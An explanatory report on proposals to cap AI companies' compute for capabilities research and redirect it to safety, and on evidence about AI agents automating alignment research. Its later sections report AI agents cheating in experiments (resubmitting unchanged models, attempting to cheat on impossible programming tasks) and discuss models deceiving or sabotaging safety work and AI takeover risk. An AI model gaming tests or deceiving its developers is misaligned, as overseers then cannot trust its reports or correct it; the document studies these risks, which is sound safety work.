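A law could bind every AI company at once, which OpenAI's own framework couldn't. In the second half of 2026, several groups proposed limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research and moving the excess to safety research and customers. Supporters call this *pacing*, because AI would reach each level of capability later. Many fear an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. No such rule is in force yet, but California legislators introduced a bill in December 2026 that would cap research compute.

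### From a log of every job to a published split

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, describes the scheme in most detail. A company would first log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record details such as who ran the job, on which chips and for how long, and which code, data or model it used (Dean and Larsen, 2026, website version). If an AI agent started further jobs, the log would link them so that an auditor could trace the work back to its origin.

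Companies may not keep such accounts yet. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement for its share sale, in which the company says it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

Next, the company would convert its chip hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more work per hour. AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. About every two weeks, the company would publish the split and its estimated error rate, along with descriptions of about 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities research. It would choose these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. An independent auditor would check the whole disclosure.

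Once outsiders can trust the figures, the company can promise to change them. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, mainly safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that also supplies training data | 2% | 1% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
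| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If all the "other research" is about safety, safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 37%. That is more than the one-third share Bengio and colleagues called for, but most of the rise comes from cutting capabilities research. If the company had added the same seven percentage points to safety without cutting capabilities research, the share would have reached only 15%. Most of the compute the company takes from capabilities goes to customers.

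Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, so they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. They published the plan quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any of its details.

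### Which work counts as capabilities research

The whole scheme depends on how the company and its auditor classify the work. Many ordinary jobs could go either way:

| Work | Reason to exempt it | Reason to count it as capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow its users' wishes | The model refuses more dangerous requests | The model also becomes more useful |
| Looking inside a model to see why it deceives people | Developers can correct the deception | The same tools may show why it fails at mathematics |
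| Testing whether a model can hack | Developers learn of a danger before release | They also learn which training made it better at hacking |
| Making a model cheaper to run | Customers get more for their money | The company can run more AI researchers on the same chips |

Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for laws or voluntary promises in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a limit on capabilities activities to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies redescribe their work to escape it. They also want the definition to be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it.

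The simplest definition of capabilities research would include everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield make exceptions for what they call narrow safety activities and narrow product development. The first exception lets companies use their remaining compute to make AI safer. Westover and Sheffield include the second because they want the public to keep getting access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would consider dropping one or both exceptions if auditors found them too hard to apply.

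Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless project as capabilities research than exempt one that speeds up AI progress. If an auditor mistakes a safety project that uses 2% of a company's compute for capabilities research, the company has to fit the project under its cap or drop it, so the loss is at most that 2%. If the auditor wrongly exempts a capabilities project of the same size, the company can expand it and describe other projects the same way, until much of its safety compute goes to capabilities. Projects that use very little compute hardly matter either way, so they would spend little effort on classifying them.

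A strict definition would also hinder some safety research. A researcher studying how to supervise the training of a frontier model would need capped compute and would have to compete for it with the people building that model. Many researchers would probably choose work that clearly falls outside the cap instead, even if they would learn less from it.

### Making companies publish their safety research

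In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed a way to avoid most of these judgements. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. It would also have to either publish all the code and results from its safety research, with limited exceptions, or donate the safety compute to outside safety nonprofits.

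Requiring companies to publish whatever they run on their safety compute makes it unprofitable to relabel other research as safety research. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million in compute and its result would be worth $15 million to a company if kept secret, but only $5 million if rivals could use it too. The company would gain $5 million by running the experiment in secret and lose $5 million by running it on safety compute and publishing the result. An auditor would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

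But a company that has to publish everything may keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to the systems people worry about. Lifland and colleagues would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. They would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked.

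Capability spillover matters far more after such a large shift. In the earlier example of a race between a capability and its safeguard, a safety project helps as long as its spillover per unit of safety research is below the ratio of capabilities research to safety research. That ratio is 16 in Larsen and Dean's "before" split. Lifland and colleagues assume that the 25% of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. Capabilities research would then total the equivalent of 10% of compute, so the ratio would fall to 0.4, and the assumed spillover of 0.2 is already half of that. A project that advances both safety and capabilities could be well worth doing today but do net harm under the new split.

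### Taking the compute from customers or from research

Larsen and Dean would give customers more compute, but in Gan's model of how a company should divide its compute, customers may have to give some up. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. As in Gan's race model, the company reaches AI that surpasses top experts in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe on the way. A regulator wants to lower that probability without hurting customers too much.

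The pace of capabilities research depends on its share of compute, *x*, and on the company's total compute, *K*:

pace ∝ √(x × K)

Halving the research share therefore slows research by only 29%. The delay is smaller than that slowdown suggests, because the company's total compute doubles every six months, so a slowed company does more of its research later, when it has more chips. Halving the share extends the 18 months to 22.

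Gan's formula also gives a rough check on Larsen and Dean's estimate. Their imaginary company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, including the customer use that supplies training data. Cutting this to 15% would roughly halve the pace. If the company needed 18 months at 66%, the formula gives about 27 months at 15%, a delay of nine months. This is reasonably close to Larsen and Dean's year, although their figure starts from a different point and comes from a different model.

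Safety research in Gan's model builds up knowledge that lowers every later risk in the same proportion. The rate of learning follows the same rule as in the race model:

learning rate = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

where *s* is the safety share and a rate of 1 is normal. Raising *s* from 5% to 14.8% makes learning 36% faster.

The regulator limits how much customers may lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of the compute that serves customers, so the limit allows customers' share of compute to fall from 45% to 35.2%. The freed 9.8 points go to safety, raising its share to 14.8%.

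Suppose the regulator now wants one more percentage point for safety. Taking it from customers delays nothing. Taking it from capabilities research delays the end of the 18 months by 0.11 months, which gives safety researchers more time and removes 25% more risk. But customers then wait longer for better models, and also for the chips that become free when the capabilities research ends. The cheaper choice therefore depends on how many of those chips could serve customers straight away. Capabilities research should give up the compute if

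√(i_after / i_now) − 1 < 0.34

where *i_now* is the customers' share before the research ends, here 35.2%, and *i_after* is their share afterwards. This works out to an *i_after* below 63.5%. If customers could use all the available chips, their share would jump to 95% and the left side would be 0.64, so customers should pay for the extra safety research. If they could never use more than 45%, it would be 0.13, and capabilities research should pay.

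The answer also changes if capabilities research starts with a larger share of computing power, because each percentage point then does less to speed it up. If that share is above about 64%, the computing power for more safety research should come from capabilities research, regardless of how much customers could use. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at most 38% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 62% and 73% for other uses. Gan concludes that Anthropic should make room for more safety research by slowing its capabilities research. This is plausible but not certain, since the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety work.

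How much customers value extra compute matters just as much, but nobody has measured this well. If that value levels off faster than the square root of compute, capabilities research should give up the compute in both cases above. If it levels off more slowly, customers should.

### Why the modelled risk falls

Gan's best results come from putting much more compute into safety at the start:

| Rule | Capabilities research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
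|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant shares, paid for by customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| More safety early, paid for by customers | 50% | Over a third at first, 5% by halfway | The rest | 51% |
| Constant shares, if customers can't use freed chips | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

Early safety research protects against more of the later danger. Customers also lose less from it, because the company has fewer chips at that point and its models are less useful. At this limit on customers' losses, also cutting capabilities research would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point beyond the early-safety rule. If the regulator let customers lose three times as much, slowing capabilities research would be worthwhile too, mostly near the start.

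If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the early-safety rule lowers it to 14%. In both cases the accumulated hazard falls by about half. Gan assumed that safety research would be equally productive in both cases, so the second result does not independently support the first.

That productivity is the most important assumption. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75% to 40%. That estimate is a judgement from the AI Futures Project. It implies that each month of ordinary safety research lowers all later hazard by about 8%, so eight months halve it. No experiment has shown that safety research works this well, or that its results will remain useful as models become much more capable.

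Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts. In one variant where the danger continues, the best constant rule with the same loss to customers leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe. The model has only one company, which obeys the regulator.

Larsen and Dean's plan would cut capabilities research by more than two thirds and give customers most of the compute. In Gan's model, customers give up compute and capabilities research continues at full pace, so the fall from 75% to 51% is not a forecast for their plan. The model still suggests that a rule for the safety share should start high and fall over time, unlike a fixed minimum.

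### Cheating and the California bill

Companies could evade a cap by misclassifying capabilities research or by doing it where auditors can't see it. Dean and Larsen think their basic audit isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which would make its research 18% faster by Gan's formula. This loophole is substantial, but the company would still be far below 66%.

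The random sample of 30 projects should expose large-scale relabelling. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category goes to capabilities research, a sample has a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If 2% does, the chance is 45%, but with a new sample every two weeks, one would soon include such a project. This assumes that a reader can recognise capabilities research from the company's own description.

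Hidden compute is harder to catch, because even a perfect audit of the chips a company declares wouldn't reveal the ones it hides. Lifland points out that this problem affects nearly every plan for slowing AI, including rules that aren't about compute. For example, a company could obey a ban on a risky training method in the data centres that auditors visit and ignore it elsewhere. It could also pay another firm to do the research. Dean and Larsen want companies to state that they aren't doing this, eventually in financial disclosures or other documents where a false statement has legal consequences.

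California's SB 27 shows how hard it is to turn these ideas into law. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers use for frontier AI research from April 2027, but it doesn't yet give the percentage. From July 2027, a state office could also set a minimum share for safety. The cap would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year.

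Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they found several gaps in it. Independent checks on the compute reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Each developer could choose how to measure its computing power, so it could pick the method that makes its research look smallest. The cap would cover only research on models above the 10²⁵ threshold. They think better methods may already let a new model below the threshold beat an older one above it, so a company could move research to smaller models. It could also leave some research to start-ups and then acquire the results.

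Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses the bill, but would not have a year earlier for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. Even if California passes the bill, Congress could override its cap. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal law that would block state rules on developing AI models for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

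### Lost services, foreign rivals and antitrust law

A cap delays useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that slowing down could postpone economic growth and cures for diseases. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers could use existing models much more in return. This would make up for less of the delay if customers need better answers rather than more of them.

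Selling that extra compute might not make up for what companies lose either. Gan cites an estimate that when prices fall, demand for language models rises by only a slightly larger percentage. If a 1% price cut raises use by 1.1%, a company that cuts prices enough to sell 2.7 times as much, as in the example, increases its revenue by only about 9%. The gain could be larger, because the estimate covers the short run and Anthropic has told investors that demand has usually exceeded its capacity. But companies that expect huge profits from the next model would still have a strong reason to oppose the cap.

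Foreign competition is probably the most serious political objection. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August that American companies were four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, so it seems a year's delay could give China the lead. They reply that Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and methods, and that China would need about a year to catch up even if American companies stopped completely. A cap would therefore slow China too, but if they have even slightly overestimated how much China copies, a year's delay could still give it the lead.

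*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the American lead depends more on chips than on a few months of research. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and compute becomes more valuable as AI systems do more of the work. The argument is weaker if China pools its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, or if export controls on chips fail. It supports a cap better than a rule that leaves chips idle, because under a cap a country can move chips from serving customers back to research if a rival gets too close.

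Companies that agreed on a cap among themselves could also face legal challenges under American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A customer could argue that an agreement to slow research is an agreement to sell worse products. Even sharing detailed compute figures might help companies coordinate their prices. A law would avoid most of this problem because each company would be obeying the government. A company can also publish its split and slow down alone. Larsen and Dean hope that others would follow, but judging by the race models, the others might take the lead instead.

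### Whether safety teams could use the compute

Raising safety's share of compute from 4% to 11% would nearly triple it. If total compute also doubled every six months, safety teams would have 11 times as much compute after a year. The number of technical safety staff has been growing by about 26% a year, so compute per person would rise almost ninefold. Gan's early-safety rule, which starts by giving safety over a third of all compute, would be even harder to carry out.

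Some safety work can use large amounts of compute without many more people. A company can run more copies of a monitoring program or repeat an experiment on larger models. University researchers are also short of compute, so donating it to outsiders would help. But access to chips doesn't replace experienced supervisors, and a company could meet the minimum with large, uninformative experiments. Lifland and colleagues recommend a minimum that rises in steps, which would let auditors check what the first 5% produced before the next increase.

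A cap has an advantage here because it doesn't require anyone to spend compute on safety research. If the safety team has no good use for its extra chips, the company can rent them to customers, and capabilities research still slows down. Safety research then grows little even as its share rises, but its researchers get more time, which was worth more than a larger share in Gan's race model.

### Waiting for a threshold

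Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose moving compute only if AI research becomes dangerous enough. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and compute either to serving customers and building new applications, or to research on safety and on making society more resilient. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

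This is much less of a burden than a permanent cap if the danger never arrives. But it doesn't raise the safety share until then, and it might not afterwards, since a company could move all the computing power to serving customers. Officials would also have to notice the danger in time. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to a related plan, in which a company stops only if it can't convince auditors that its model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking at the edge.

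If only the large training runs were delayed, researchers would keep finding better methods, and a company could use them all at once when it resumed training. Lifland calls this a software overhang. A cap on all capabilities research reduces this overhang because it also slows the search for better methods.

Another option is to let companies use only older models for AI research, for example ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. SB 27 includes both such a delay and the cap. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as delays or slightly better. They would ideally use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a delay does more once AI systems carry out most of the research. A delay alone wouldn't move any compute to safety research.

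### Taxing capabilities research or subsidising safety

A government could also change the price of compute instead of requiring a fixed split. Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on compute for capabilities research and $500 million on compute for safety. A 10% tax on the capabilities compute would raise $800 million. If the company changed nothing and the government spent all the revenue on safety research, safety's share of the total would rise from 6% to 14%.

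Unlike a cap, a tax lets a company with an especially valuable project proceed if it pays the tax. But the government can't know in advance how much research the tax will prevent. A company that expects to win a race worth hundreds of billions of dollars may pay 10% more for its chips without slowing down. Gan cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. The developer that worries least about its models has the least reason to hold back, though it may have the greatest need to.

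This tax would need the same classification as a cap, and a company would save money on every chip it relabelled. Jones has raised the idea of taxing all AI chips to pay for safety research. That would need no classification, but it would also make AI more expensive for hospitals and schools. A subsidy for safety compute would bring back the relabelling problem and may pay for work that companies would have done anyway. Paying only for compute above what a company used for safety the year before, and only if it publishes the results, would reduce both problems.

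## How much safety research can AI systems do?

A safety team that is short of researchers but not chips could have AI systems do some of its research. When they led OpenAI's Superalignment team, Sutskever and Leike proposed automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes this automation as the AI companies' main alignment strategy. A new researcher needs months of training and an experienced supervisor, but a company can start another copy of a model in minutes. AI agents are already good at safety problems where a test can score the answer, but they do much worse where somebody has to judge whether a method or conclusion makes sense.

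More AI labour won't necessarily raise safety's share, because the same systems also do capabilities research. If AI triples both kinds of research, the share doesn't change. The best evidence on how much AI speeds up a company's research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

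Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI contributed less to the acceleration. When researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. After accounting for this, AI's contribution falls to less than half of the acceleration. This matters for safety's share of AI research because a company could give most of the extra compute to capabilities teams.

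### What ten times the labour would buy

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a simple formula for how labour and compute for experiments combine:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Increasing labour tenfold with the same compute multiplies progress by 10^0.55, or about 3.5, because researchers still have to wait for chips to test their extra ideas. Increasing both tenfold multiplies progress by ten.

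The exponents are a judgement about capabilities research, not a measurement, and may not apply to safety research. Redwood also considers two quite different pairs of exponents somewhat plausible. The last column of the table adds the increase in safety compute at Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company, where safety's share of compute rises from 4% to 11%.

| Exponents for labour and compute | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 10 times the labour and 2.75 times the compute |
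|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 5.0 times | 6.8 times |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 3.5 times | 5.6 times |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 2.0 times | 4.1 times |

Safety research may depend more on labour than capabilities research does, since many safety experiments need only a few chips. If safety research's labour exponent were 0.7 and capabilities research's were 0.55, giving both ten times the labour would raise the ratio of safety to capabilities progress by 41%. But if a company also gave its capabilities teams ten times the compute and left safety's compute unchanged, capabilities research would go ten times as fast and safety research only five times as fast, so the ratio would fall to half its original level.

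A tenfold increase in labour is also a demanding standard, because in the formula it means that everyone at the company does everything ten times as fast. Having ten times as many workers in parallel would help much less, because they have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, but Redwood's best guess was that the same model was equivalent to everyone working about 1.55 times as fast, which would make research only 27% faster. Newer models presumably help more.

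### Problems with a clear score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that existing tests can measure. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), leaking private information, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, the agents had to find a way to train a small open model to behave better.

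The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Four first surveyed earlier research on the problem, and then five worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their scores and code, so they could build on each other's methods. They weren't allowed to train the model on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

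The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. In automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the newly trained models did better in almost every case. But the agents didn't eliminate the failures. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

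Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This victory is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't improve them. The agents could try repeatedly, and their result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by two points, the top-scoring one would look about five points better than it is. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents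 had little to beat.

The agents are cheap, though. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus the cost of the chips for training. One human idea could cost $1,200. A safety team could reasonably have agents search for methods and then ask researchers to improve the best ones, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents, which did about as well in 30 runs that began with one as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

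A smaller experiment came closer to how a company would use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not invent new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72%. But Sonnet was working directly to raise the audit score, while Anthropic's training also had to deal with problems the audit doesn't cover.

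### Problems that need judgement

AI agents did far worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer the main questions from two unpublished papers. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. The agents, again running on Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

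The authors rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and started from ideas much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small, artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

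The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human authors later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of self-review. But the agents mostly responded to the criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better experiment.

Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when given one of the questions, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. However, stronger models have come out since.

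*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a narrower kind of judgement, whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers often disagreed, so Baig and colleagues had them discuss their scores with a partner and revise them. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and where the researcher felt strongly confident. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

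The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even this result could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. These results show no sign that models become good judges of research as they become more capable in general, though the researchers themselves may be wrong about which proposals are better.

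Studies of AI research in general find a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers that researchers later published. The models could choose the same tasks as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In blind comparisons by experts, the models' proposals fell furthest behind the papers on expected success. *rTaste* (2026) found that agents are better at checking a recent paper and taking its obvious next steps than at moving beyond it. The checks are still useful for safety research because they cost only a few dollars each and people rarely have time to repeat each other's experiments.

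A clear score makes judgement much less important. Chen and colleagues' agents could be wrong about nearly all of their 150 or so methods, because they could find out whether each one worked with half an hour of training and a test. If each trial had taken two days, the five agents would have tested only five methods in the same 48 hours. Some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked on its own for days, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities.

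*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why safety research has more problems of this kind. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, such as how many programming tasks a model completes. Safety researchers want to know whether a model will behave well when it has the power to do serious harm, and they can't safely give it that power to find out. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal.

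This difference could make AI lower safety's share of research progress. Suppose that judgement takes up half of the time on a safety project but only a tenth of the time on a capabilities project, and that AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The safety project then takes 55% of its former time and the capabilities project takes 19%. Safety research becomes 1.8 times as fast and capabilities research 5.3 times as fast, so the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress falls by about two thirds. The fractions are invented, but any large difference in the same direction would have a similar effect.

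### Giving safety more of the AI labour

A company could counter this by reserving some of its AI labour for safety. Suppose AI agents do all of its research, and the share of them working on safety rises from 6% to 24%, with no change in the compute for experiments. By Redwood's formula, safety research would go 2.1 times as fast and capabilities research would slow by 11%, so the ratio of safety to capabilities progress would be 2.4 times as high. If safety's share of the compute for experiments also rose from 6% to 24%, the ratio would be almost five times as high.

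AI agents run on chips, so reserving their labour for safety research partly means reserving compute. A promise to do so would need the same auditing as a compute promise. It would also need a schedule, which OpenAI's 20% compute promise lacked. No AI company seems to have promised safety research a fixed share of its AI labour.

Giving safety teams new models before anyone else in the company would be easier to check, because the company only has to record who used a model and when. Suppose a new model makes researchers four times as productive and the previous one makes them twice as productive. While only the safety team has the new model, the ratio of safety to capabilities progress is 46% higher than if both teams had the old one. California's SB 27 would delay the use of new models for AI research, so exempting safety research from the delay would give safety teams a head start.

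The drawback of using the newest model is that people understand it least, so a safety team that relies on it to check its own behaviour might get misleading answers. Sonnet's work on Opus suggests a compromise in which an older model studies a newer one, and the newest model helps only with work that a test can score.

Better tests would let agents do more of the research. frmsaul points out that companies have many benchmarks for AI that does capabilities research, and that some data companies sell tasks for it, while safety research has far fewer of both. Suitable safety tasks include resisting attempts to get past a model's safeguards and finding a hidden flaw deliberately trained into a model. Automating these would leave people more time to decide what to measure and to interpret surprising results.

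Researchers can also build tests for less clear-cut work. UK AISI, the institute that runs the Alignment Project, asks for benchmarks that cover tasks without a single correct answer, such as giving research advice. TASTE suggests that building these benchmarks will be slow and expensive, because even experienced researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using the notes, code and meeting records of finished research projects whose results a model hasn't seen. Researchers could then test whether an agent continues a project as sensibly as the original researchers did. A funder could require its grantees to keep such records, which would cost little.

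Any benchmark for safety research can also help capabilities research. An agent that learns to design good experiments on deception will probably design better experiments on other subjects. This spillover should be smallest for datasets about specific dangers and largest for tests of general research skill, but the general tests would also help most with judgement.

Outside researchers need money to use the models. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, so $1 million would pay for about 1,000 such searches, not counting the chips for training. The same amount would pay for just over three years of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues' survey took place before agents could do this kind of work, but its recommendation to subsidise access to frontier models is more valuable now that access also provides labour.

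A funder could avoid paying for model use that a laboratory would have bought anyway by giving credits only for new projects, or to people with a well-defined problem and no budget. Credits would probably help most with problems on which progress can already be scored. On open-ended questions, Kirgis and colleagues' agents did not use their full budget.

### Convincing but wrong research

Cheap safety research by AI systems could also make people less safe if much of it is wrong and nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI system deliberately sabotages the work. A company might use one generation of models to study the next, collect hundreds of encouraging results, and release a dangerous model because the evidence looked strong.

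Some researchers think mistakes will be harder to find in research done by AI systems than in research done by humans. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that a person never would. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. AI systems also produce so much work that reviewers have less time for each paper.

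Even correct papers can mislead if they share an assumption. Suppose that ten papers each find that a new model seems honest, and that each finding is three times as likely if the model is honest as if it is secretly working against its developers. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, ten independent findings would lower the probability that the model is deceptive to about 0.002%. If all ten depend on the same method in the same way, they count as only one finding, and the probability falls only to 25%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share an assumption in this way.

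Human researchers make mistakes too, and science usually corrects them through further experiments. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most subjects but think relying on it here is dangerous, because the experiment that reveals the mistake may be the release of the dangerous model. Their argument is much weaker for research that doesn't affect the decision to release a model. If an agent finds a bad way to reduce sycophancy in a small model, a later test can expose it before anyone is hurt.

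Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that good design can reduce the problem. Their agents couldn't see the final test, and a monitoring program checked each agent's code against its description. A later search of the records found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the search may have missed some cheating. Other models have behaved worse on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks.

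For research without a clear score, the main proposals are to train AI systems on similar tasks that people can check, or to divide a hard judgement into parts that are easier to check. It is difficult to know whether skill on the easier tasks carries over to the hard ones. When a judgement is divided, someone still has to combine the parts, and shared assumptions cause the most error at that step. Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new experiments, chosen to be as informative as possible, that people can check carefully.

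Companies could also measure how well their reviewers work. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with the help of AI. If the reviewers missed 30 of 100 hidden errors, the company would know not to treat a clean review as proof that a model is safe. It could run this experiment now, while people can still recognise most of the errors themselves.
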